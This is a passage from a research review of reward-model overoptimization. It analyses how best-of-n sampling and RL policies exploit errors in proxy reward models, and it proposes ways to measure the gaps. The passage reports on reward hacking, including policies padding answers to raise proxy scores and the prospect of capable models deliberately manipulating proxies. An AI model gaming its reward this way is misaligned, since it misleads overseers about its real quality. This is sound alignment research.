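In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the clean relationship with data size that the 2022 experiments had lacked. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, computed the best-of-n curve up to n = 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded its highest average gold reward. They found that this peak follows

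$$a + b\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

When the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula explained nearly all the variation in peak height, with $R^2$ values of 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972 from the smallest proxy to the largest. For the smallest proxy, a formula linear in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. Formulas based on $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ did much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. For the two larger proxies, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over all three alternatives.

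The near-tie is unsurprising because $\log M$ rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, a linear function of $\log M$ reproduces $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, so almost any data that fit one will fit the other. The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish very quickly, but it gives much weaker support for the square root.

The researchers repeated the experiment with random Bradley–Terry labels, 33.6% of which disagreed with the gold ranking. For the smallest proxy, $R^2$ fell to 0.951, below the 0.954 for $\log M$. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, it was 0.963, compared with 0.957 for $\log M$. They suggest that the predicted pattern may need a larger number of noisy labels to emerge clearly.

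They also approximated the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective by reweighting the sampled responses, without training a policy. With exact labels, the fits were 0.991, 0.989 and 0.970, nearly the same as for best-of-n.

The effect of $M$ is hard to interpret because the numbers of comparisons, prompts and updates all increased together. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained the proxy for one pass in batches of 600. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and gave the proxy one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 updates. The earlier experiment with repeated passes suggests that extra updates alone wouldn't have helped much, but it doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

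The fits also use only the height of each peak, not the n at which it occurs. They show how much gold reward a developer can gain from a dataset with the best choice of n, but not how quickly proxy and gold reward diverge as n grows past the peak.

### A ceiling without a divergence

Aouad and colleagues explain the square root with a model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy receives the results of $M$ comparisons, then chooses among the suitable responses while staying within $K$ nats of a reference policy that is independent of the rewards. Two limits apply to the average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$.

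The KL limit comes from an inequality that holds for any positive $t$:

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the suitable ones it has information about. The highest of $m$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Combining the two limits gives

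$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If every compared response suited every prompt ($p = 1$), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the data limit by only 37%. Searching beyond about $\log(pM)$ nats can't add much, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify a better response.

To show that a policy can come close to this upper bound, the researchers choose $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair. This uses no more than $M$ comparisons and, with exact labels, reveals the complete ranking. For large datasets and KL budgets, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound. With noisy labels, the gain grows at the same rate, with a constant that depends on the amount of noise.

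Their proof uses a special proxy, the posterior mean of gold reward:

$$\hat r(i;T) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid T],$$

where $R_i$ is the gold reward of response $i$ and $T$ is the set of comparison results. In other words, the proxy gives each response the average gold reward one should expect after seeing the data. Let $A$ be the set of suitable responses and $J$ the response that the policy chooses. The policy knows only $T$ and $A$, and $A$ carries no information about the rewards, so

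$$\mathbb{E}[R_J] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \pi(i\mid T,A)\,\mathbb{E}[R_i\mid T,A]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \pi(i\mid T,A)\,\hat r(i;T)\Big].$$

The left side is expected gold reward and the right side is expected proxy reward. They are equal for every policy that uses this information, however strongly it optimizes the proxy. The average gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore zero at every KL budget and in every score band. The same was true of the halved proxy in the normal-noise example, because it is the posterior mean there.

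Gold reward can't fall in this model either, because a larger KL budget still allows every policy that a smaller one allowed. The highest expected proxy reward therefore can't go down, and expected gold reward is equal to it. Aouad and colleagues advise against letting the KL budget outgrow $\log(pM)$ because of the risk of overoptimization, but with their proxy a larger budget would at worst bring no further gain. The theory explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls or why proxy reward keeps rising after gold reward stops.

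A divergence must come from the ways a trained reward model differs from a posterior mean. A posterior mean pulls the score of an unfamiliar response towards the overall average, while a neural network may extrapolate and give it a very high score. The theoretical model also leaves out generalization, except through $p$. In that model, a policy gets no information about a response that was not in any comparison. In the experiment, the proxies scored new responses to new prompts, so any accuracy in their scores came from generalization. The close fit of $\sqrt{\log M}$ therefore doesn't show that the theoretical model describes how trained proxies improve.

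### How much damage a given average error can do

The worst case for best-of-n depends on whether a proxy's errors are concentrated or spread out. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy, $\varepsilon^2$. For rewards between 0 and $R$, they prove that best-of-n falls short of a chosen target policy by at most about

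$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to constant factors and once n is large enough.

$C$ measures how well the reference policy covers the target policy's responses. It is the average, over the target's responses, of how many times more likely each response is under the target than under the reference policy. For a target that draws only from the best 1% of responses, $C$ is 100. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's.

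The second term grows with n. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times more likely, so the mean squared error among the responses it selects is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average size of their errors is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. This worst case requires nearly all the error to be on responses that best-of-n selects.

A proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs doesn't show whether it is safe to use with best-of-n. For a gold reward between 0 and 1, two very different proxies can both have an error of 0.1. The first is off by 0.1 on every response, so best-of-n always picks a response within 0.2 of the best in the sample, however large n is. The second is correct on 99% of responses but gives the top score to the remaining 1%, which are worthless. With this proxy, best-of-n returns a worthless response 63% of the time at n = 100.

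Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow roughly as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, by putting errors on responses that are rare under the reference policy. They show that the best n grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so cutting the error to an eighth would allow about four times as many samples. These worst-case results prove that concentrated errors are dangerous, but they don't show how common such errors are in real reward models.

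Their alternative method sets a limit, fixed as n grows, on how much more likely selection can make any response. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with an OpenAssistant reward model and several reference policies. Under best-of-n, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. With the limit in place, proxy reward leveled off and accuracy didn't show the same decline.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays finite as n grows, but it uses the largest error on any response instead of the mean squared error. It also multiplies that error by a factor that depends on how likely the reference policy is to write the best response. If that probability is one in a million, the factor is at least 1,000, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative unless the largest error is below 0.001. The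 bound therefore offers little reassurance for long responses, whose individual probabilities are usually far smaller.

### Where recent curves turn down

Peaks below n = 512 also appear with recent reward models on tasks that have checkable answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored each answer by whether it was correct. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew with all three reward models they tried, including two small ones from the Skywork V2 series.

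They also tested a penalty for unfamiliar responses, using a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The method subtracts this network's prediction error from each response's proxy score, because a large error means the response is probably unlike the ordinary ones. The table shows accuracy with the OpenAssistant reward model on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

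| Task | Proxy alone, peak | Proxy alone, n = 512 | Proxy and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, the proxy's highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. Only 1.7% of the picks at n = 512 were correct, compared with 17.3% at a smaller n. The 1.7% is an average over all picks, but about 95% of them rank in the top 0.6% of responses by proxy score, so fewer than 2% of the picks from that band can be correct. Some of the incorrect picks may have been answers in the wrong format, since the paper describes top-scoring responses that ignored the instruction on how to present the final answer.

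Yu and colleagues interpret the gains from the penalty as evidence that the proxy overrates responses unlike those in its training data, which would be extremal Goodhart. The last column allows another explanation. At n = 512, selecting the most familiar response, without directly using the proxy's score, beat selecting by the proxy on all three tasks, so familiarity may be a good sign of correctness for this language model. The penalty could then help even if the proxy overrated unfamiliar responses no more than others. The penalty also did not entirely remove the decline. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with n, but its figures show a drop from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%.

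Two problems from the paper show how pooling scores across prompts can mislead. For the first problem, an incorrect answer had the highest proxy score of 1,000 responses, at 0.15. For the second, a correct answer scored 0.31 but ranked only 976th.

The quality of the proxy can determine whether gold reward peaks within the tested range of n. Aminian and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses from Olmo-2 1B, a small open language model, to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used a language-model judge as the gold reward. Harmlessness declined at large n with Beaver 7B, which they call a weak proxy, but they report no such decline with ArmoRM 8B, a strong proxy whose scores are close to the judge's. The weak proxy had little useful effect even before the decline. Harmlessness stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 with it, while the strong proxy's plot extends from 0.50 to about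 0.85.

This test could have missed errors at still higher ranks. At n = 256, only 2.5% of picks come from the top 0.01% of responses, so average gold reward would fall by about 2.5% even if every response there were worthless.

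## Direct checks on top-scoring responses

Best-of-n curves give only indirect evidence about the highest-scoring responses, but researchers have examined those responses more directly in a few studies. In 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that their reward models become "progressively less calibrated and less robust at higher scores". A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring of two responses as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the two scores.

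### Accuracy among high scorers

The calibration plot that Bai and colleagues cite for this claim doesn't test it. They grouped held-out pairs of responses by the difference in score, then checked how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher scorer. The predictions of reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched these rates very well, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. But a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones land in the same group if their score differences are equal, so the plot doesn't isolate high scores.

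An appendix reports a more direct check, using only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The appendix gives three possible reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would be less accurate on pairs with similar scores. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the reward model picks the preferred response in 73% of random pairs but in only about 60% of pairs where both responses are in the top 10%. Showing that calibration gets worse would therefore require comparing measured accuracy with predicted accuracy at each threshold. Using a single threshold for all prompts also selects more responses from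 prompts whose scores are all shifted upward by a large constant.

Bai and colleagues believe the cause is a lack of data at high scores. Their base dataset had about 44,000 comparisons. If the two responses in each pair were independent draws, both would be in the top 1% for their prompt in only about 4 pairs, so a reward model would learn almost nothing about how to rank top-scoring responses against each other. But about 870 pairs would compare a top-1% response with a lower-ranked one. Scarce data therefore explains misordered good responses more easily than bad responses with top scores, unless there are so many kinds of bad response that each appears only a few times.

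Their remedy was to train the best policy they could, collect human comparisons of its responses, add these to the data, and train new reward models and policies. In a controlled test, they compared the base dataset with an equally large mixture drawn in equal parts from the base models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence for the remedy, but the test measured the final policy, not the reward model's calibration at high scores.

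The same data includes human labels on heavily selected responses, which are rare. A reward model trained on all the data agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the base models, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the trained policies. This decline is modest, and a calibrated reward model could show one of the same size just because the responses had become more alike.

Recent calibration studies also mostly leave the question open. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, reports that accuracy rises steadily as one drops pairs with small score differences. This again relates accuracy to the gap between two scores rather than to how high the scores are.

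*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a much worse figure for a Skywork V2 reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Applying the logistic function to its score for a single answer gives a 90% predicted chance that the answer is correct, when the true rate is 47%. But the zero point of such scores is arbitrary, so subtracting a constant could remove much of this error.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to the right answer, consistently overestimated that chance, particularly when a weaker language model was writing the solution or the problems were harder. The paper pools errors from all scores, so the overestimation could be the same at every score. If so, setting the average gap to zero at the reference policy would remove it.

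### Checkable answers in the top band

The most direct evidence comes from tasks where a program or an answer key can judge each response. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five such tasks. For each combination of model and task, they computed a "tail excess", which is negative when the highest-scoring responses are correct less often than a baseline. It was negative in six of a possible 65 combinations. In those six, limiting the strength of selection raised correctness by about 9 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 5 to 14).

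Reward models can fail badly on the responses they score highest, but most of these models didn't at the ranks tested. Their curves run only to n = 32, where about 3% of the selected responses come from the top 0.1%, so rarer errors could easily have gone undetected.

The result also depends on which model wrote the responses. On a Python programming benchmark, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 for responses from Llama 3 8B and −0.127 for responses from Claude 3 Haiku. By n = 32, correctness had fallen from its peak by 1 point for Llama's responses and by 18 points for Claude's. An experimenter who checked only Llama's responses would have concluded that the reward model's top scores were safe to use.

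### Selecting with one reward model and scoring with another

When no answer key exists, a second reward model can check the first. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models of the same kind, A and B, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They drew up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, selected the response that A scored highest, and recorded B's score for it. With standard reward models, the gap between A's and B's scores widened as the number of responses per prompt grew.

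They used this check to test compositional reward models. In these, a language model rates each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and a logistic regression combines the ratings with the response's length into one score. The scores from two compositional models stayed much closer together than those from two standard models, even at n = 256.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) repeated the check with features that a language model had found automatically. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, A and B diverged only a little, and only at higher n. On SHP, a dataset of human-written answers, they diverged substantially from about four responses onwards. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that comparisons in SHP vary so much that reward models overfit to noise. The reward models also learned from human-written answers but scored machine-written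 ones, which may have contributed.

A divergence at n = 4 can't be a fault confined to the highest-scoring responses, because the best of four responses ranks only at the 80th percentile on average. Random error is enough to produce such a divergence. If A and B have normally distributed scores with the same variance and a correlation of $c$, then B's average score for the selected response is $c$ times A's, whatever n is. The difference between them therefore grows from the second draw onwards. If a failure affected only top scorers, B's average score would fall below $c$ times A's at large n, so plotting one model's score against the other's would be more informative than plotting only the difference.

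A and B can also agree without either being accurate. If both always preferred the longer answer, they would agree perfectly. In *Dataset Featurization*, the most consistent models on SHP used only five features and were 61.9% accurate, while models with 50 features reached 67.9%.

Go and colleagues ran two tests that don't have this weakness. In the first, they trained proxies on labels from a gold model. The proxy–gold gap was smaller for the compositional proxies than for the standard ones, and it began to widen later. In the second, the language model Claude 2 compared best-of-16 picks with randomly chosen responses. On the helpfulness dataset, it preferred the standard model's picks 59% of the time and those of a compositional model built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model 74% of the time. On SHP, the figures were 56% and 58%, too close to distinguish given standard errors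 of about 4 points.

### Accuracy and loss after optimization

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it matters whether that accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against the model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs.

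For each pair, Wen and colleagues divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. If optimizing the proxy raises gold reward by 1 point and direct optimization raises it by 2, the ratio is 0.5. The rank correlation between this ratio and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They call the relationship weak, which seems to understate the best-of-n correlation, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different results.

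Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The weak correlation for best-of-n makes sense because rescaling a proxy's scores changes its calibration but not which response scores highest.

Next, they tested which responses to use when measuring accuracy. They sorted responses by gold reward and drew the better and worse member of each test pair from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which fits the argument in *Chasing the Tail* that accuracy on excellent responses matters most when optimization is strong. But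 because the ranking is by gold reward, the most harmful error, a terrible response with a very high proxy score, doesn't appear near the top.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if the proxy's only fault were independent normal noise. Let $k$ again be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from gold reward. They give accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but a classical formula for the normal distribution gives the answer directly:

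$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{k}}{\pi}.$$

Under the same assumptions, best-of-n with the proxy earns a fraction $\sqrt{k}$ of what it would earn with the gold model, for every n.

| Accuracy | k | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

The measured results included clear outliers. With noise alone, two proxies with the same accuracy would do equally well, and neither would ever make gold reward fall. But as n grew, gold reward fell noticeably with almost every proxy when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of the labels reversed, though it hardly fell with any proxy when the gold model was the one trained on unaltered labels.

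The proxies were nearly the same in both cases, so the fall in gold reward must depend heavily on the gold model. Wen and colleagues suggest that more complex Goodhart effects are involved. A simpler possibility is that the corrupted gold model underrated some good responses that the proxies ranked highly. A falling gold-reward curve is evidence of worse responses only to the extent that the gold model scores those responses accurately.

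Their proxies also differ only in the share of reversed labels. Reward models that differ in architecture and training data could have more varied errors, and accuracy might predict less. On SHP, the 50-feature model in *Dataset Featurization* had the highest accuracy of the four models compared, but its best-of-n picks had the lowest win rate, at 55%.

### Errors that two reward models share

A gold model can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by overrating the same responses as the proxy. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the proxy and gold model each add a shared error with a variance of 0.5 and a separate error with a variance of 0.5. At n = 100, the response selected by the proxy has an average proxy score of 3.55, an average gold score of 2.66 and an average true quality of 1.77. The gap between the proxy and gold scores is 0.89, which is half the gap between the proxy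 score and true quality.

Shared errors can do more harm when they are rare and large. If both reward models give top scores to the same worthless 1% of responses, the second model's score keeps rising while quality collapses, and the experiment shows no overoptimization. For this reason, Bai and colleagues describe their comparisons between two reward models trained on separate halves of the data as inconclusive.

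There are good reasons to expect such errors. In Go and colleagues' check, the two compositional models get their feature ratings from the same language model and differ only in 14 fitted coefficients. If that language model rates a confident falsehood as factual, both compositional models will overrate it. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models share a starting model and most of their training labels.

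Errors in top-scoring responses can also be hard to spot by reading. Gui and colleagues found that incorrect programs with very high scores were polished rather than malformed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* found that one calibration worked across several domains but not for code, and suggests this is because a model that reads a program without running it can't detect an edge case that fails a hidden test. A second reader would often miss the same bug, but running the program would reveal it.

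Fluent but false answers may mislead human judges too. Bai and colleagues found three test pairs on which their reward model confidently but wrongly scored a well-written, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of these answers explained the US presidential election fluently but gave the wrong number of electoral votes needed to win. A labeler who didn't check the number might well have chosen it too. Human labels on top-scoring responses are a useful check only if labelers have the time and means to verify the answers.

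### How to measure the gap by score band

None of these studies gives human or otherwise independent labels for fixed score bands within each prompt, from the middle of the ranking to the extreme top. The measurement would not be especially expensive:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts and draw 1,000 or more responses to each from the reference policy.
2. Score every response with the proxy and rank the responses within each prompt.
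3. Pick one response at random from each of several bands, such as the middle tenth, the top 5% excluding the top 1%, and the top 1%.
4. Have labelers rate these responses without seeing their scores or bands, and check facts or run code where possible.
5. Score the same responses with the gold model, if there is one.

Measurements in *InfAlign* (2024) support ranking responses within each prompt. The paper plots scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. The relationship varies considerably between prompts, so a fixed score cut-off could select only a few responses to one prompt but a large share of those to another.

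The number of labels depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations between two bands, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each band needs about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent labels. For $\delta = 0.3$, that is about 175 per band, or 525 for three bands. If rating noise is as large as the real variation in quality, a true difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.21 in the labels, and the requirement doubles to about 350 per band.

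Taking several responses per prompt requires less sampling but more labels, because the top ten responses to one prompt may all share the same mistake. With five labels per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, a band would need 315 labels instead of 175.

Experimenters should compare the results with the gaps that ordinary noise predicts, which differ between bands. In the earlier example with equal variances for gold reward and noise, average gold reward is 1.35 for responses in the top 5% but below the top 1%, and 1.88 for those in the top 1%. If labelers rated the two bands equally, the normal-noise model would be wrong even though gold reward had not fallen. An experimenter could estimate $k$ from the lower bands, use it to predict average gold reward in the top band, and test whether the measured average is lower.

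A single summary number would obscure how large the proxy's error is among top-scoring responses. Expected calibration error, the most common such number, averages the errors of all score bins, weighted by the number of responses in each. If a proxy were off by 0.5 in its top 1% and perfect elsewhere, its expected calibration error would be only 0.005. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also uses a version that weights all non-empty bins equally, which would raise the figure to 0.05 if the top 1% filled one of ten bins. Another of its measures counts only overestimates, which are the errors that selection exploits. Reporting the signed gap for each score band would be clearer than any of these averages.

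Step 5 would show how far shared errors distort experiments with gold models. If the gold model's scores match the labelers' in the middle of the ranking but are higher in the top 1%, published best-of-n curves probably understate the gap there. Labeling a few hundred responses would cost far less than replacing the gold model with people throughout.

For mathematics and programming, an experimenter might not need new labels. Yano and colleagues already have pools of 10,000 scored responses with checkable answers. The top 1% of each pool contains 100 responses, and the top 0.1% contains 10. Sorting each pool by score would show how many responses in each band are correct for each problem. A test with n = 32 hardly reaches these ranks.

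## Reinforcement learning: gaps across the whole policy or in its top-scoring outputs

If a best-of-n curve falls, gold reward must drop somewhere as proxy rank rises among the reference policy's responses. This doesn't follow from a falling reinforcement learning curve, because training can produce responses that the reference policy would practically never write. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times more likely, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained policies to a KL divergence above 200 nats, which best-of-n would need about $10^{87}$ samples to reach.

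Responses this far from the reference policy can look ordinary. Suppose a response is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the trained policy makes each token 2.7 times as likely as the reference policy does. Each token then adds about 1 nat, for a total of about 200 nats. Each word choice is ordinary, but the reference policy would almost never produce the whole sequence.

Training can also lower average gold reward even if gold reward never falls as proxy reward rises within a policy's outputs. Suppose the reference policy writes only concise answers, and the proxy scores them correctly. Padding an answer raises its proxy reward by 2 points and lowers its gold reward by 1. If the policy learns to pad every answer, average gold reward drops by 1 and the gap between proxy and gold reward grows from 0 to 3. Gold reward still rises with proxy reward among both the concise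 and the padded answers, so sorting either policy's outputs by proxy reward would not reveal the problem.

Best-of-n uses only the order of scores, but reinforcement learning also responds to their size. Shang and colleagues point out that reward errors can slow training even when they don't change the ranking of policies.

### Three patterns behind one average gap

Suppose a trained policy has an average proxy–gold gap of 1 point. Any of these patterns could produce it:

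- **Broad overrating:** the proxy overrates every output by 1 point.
- **Rare overrating:** on every prompt, the proxy overrates one output in ten by 10 points and scores the rest correctly.
- **Affected prompts:** on one prompt in ten, the proxy overrates every output by 10 points. It scores all outputs to the other prompts correctly.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as gold reward plus bias plus noise and defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training. All three patterns fit that definition.

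An experimenter needs proxy and gold scores for individual outputs to tell whether the gap is spread across the whole policy or concentrated in its top-scoring outputs. The table assumes that gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, so an output scored 10 points too high ranks above nearly all the correctly scored ones.

| Pattern | Gap in the top 10% for each prompt | Gap in the top 10% of all outputs pooled | If one output is overrated, chance that another to the same prompt is too |
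|---|---|---|---|
| Broad overrating | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Rare overrating | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Affected prompts | 1 | 10 | 100% |

A list of top-scoring outputs pooled across prompts looks the same whether the reward model overrates occasional outputs on any prompt or overrates outputs on certain prompts. Scoring two outputs per prompt is the minimum needed to tell these cases apart.

Training also tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, which Bai and colleagues note as a concern for collecting varied data. If a policy gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, the gap between proxy and gold reward can't be much larger for its top-scoring answers than for the rest. As a policy loses variety, the proxy should therefore become less likely to overrate only a few of its answers, unless the remaining variation is in the feature that the proxy scores wrongly.

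### The 2022 law for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that average gold reward during PPO training follows a different curve from best-of-n:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, with different values from those for best-of-n. The slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which reaches zero at

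$$d = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

At this point gold reward equals $\beta d$. It returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e \approx 2.7$ times its value at the peak, where KL divergence is about 7.4 times its peak value. The table compares the two laws, with KL divergence measured relative to each method's peak.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning, share of peak gold reward | Best-of-n, share of peak gold reward |
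|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

The logarithm makes gold reward decline more gradually in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, but this doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. A training run can easily reach several times the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks, while best-of-n would need an enormous number of samples to get that far.

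For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size and vary only $\beta$, which was smaller for larger proxies. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A small error in a fitted $\beta$ would therefore cause a large error in the predicted peak.

Gao and colleagues also use $\alpha$ to measure regressional Goodhart in reinforcement learning, but it is harder to interpret than in the best-of-n law. The reinforcement-learning law has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and $\alpha$ is the gold reward at $d = 1$. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would mix part of $\beta$ into $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ does not fully separate the effect of noise from other effects.

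The researchers acknowledge that the law probably fails near the origin. They tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which gives a finite slope there, but it extrapolated much worse. They also tried powers of $d$, but the best-fitting exponents were so small that the curves closely resembled the logarithm. The evidence for this law is somewhat weaker than for the best-of-n law, whose formula they fixed before collecting data at higher KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, they chose the formula after seeing the curves, then checked that a fit to the early part of a curve predicted the rest.

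Later experiments have confirmed that gold reward rises and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* described the pattern in 2023. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues found it with small open models, whose gold reward dropped below its starting level beyond about 200 nats. The logarithmic formula doesn't seem to have had a comparable retest. Aouad and colleagues left policy training to future work. Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating their results, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but more capable models might be able to.

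### Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and more to overoptimize. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

Gao and colleagues caution against comparing methods by KL divergence, because some of the divergence may affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. For example, if a policy starts opening every response with a phrase that the reference policy opens with once in 1,000 responses, this alone adds 6.9 nats, more than the total KL divergence of best-of-1,000.

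They also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and the two methods looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning had the larger gap, since it needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n. Later, it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. These 2022 curves suggest that reinforcement learning early in training produces overrated responses that best-of-n rarely selects, but eventually also produces good responses that best-of-n cannot reach. Each point is an average over a policy's outputs, so the larger early gap could come from any of the three patterns.

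At any given KL divergence, a KL penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. It raised proxy reward but left gold reward about the same, so the extra proxy reward was almost entirely error. The researchers found this by varying the penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. The penalty also made gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would.

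The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO already discourages large changes from one update to the next, which indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence. The researchers don't know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Other experiments described here don't settle the matter, because their penalties are small. At 100 nats, Bai and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001 took 0.1 points off the reward, and Wolf and colleagues' coefficient of 0.0001 took off 0.01.

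Gao and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both policies throughout training, though the larger one improved less, as in best-of-n. They found similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy also moved a shorter distance from its starting point in the same number of steps, although they had expected it to exploit the proxy faster.

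Results from newer models also support the finding that a larger policy doesn't necessarily exploit a proxy more, although the quantity measured differs from the 2022 gap. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak language-model judge. They measured how often a stronger panel rejected the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. This rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes.

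### Training on one half of the data and testing on the other

In the split-data experiment mentioned earlier, Bai and colleagues ran the largest early test with proxies trained on human preferences. Their train preference model (PM) supplies the training reward, and their test PM only checks the results.

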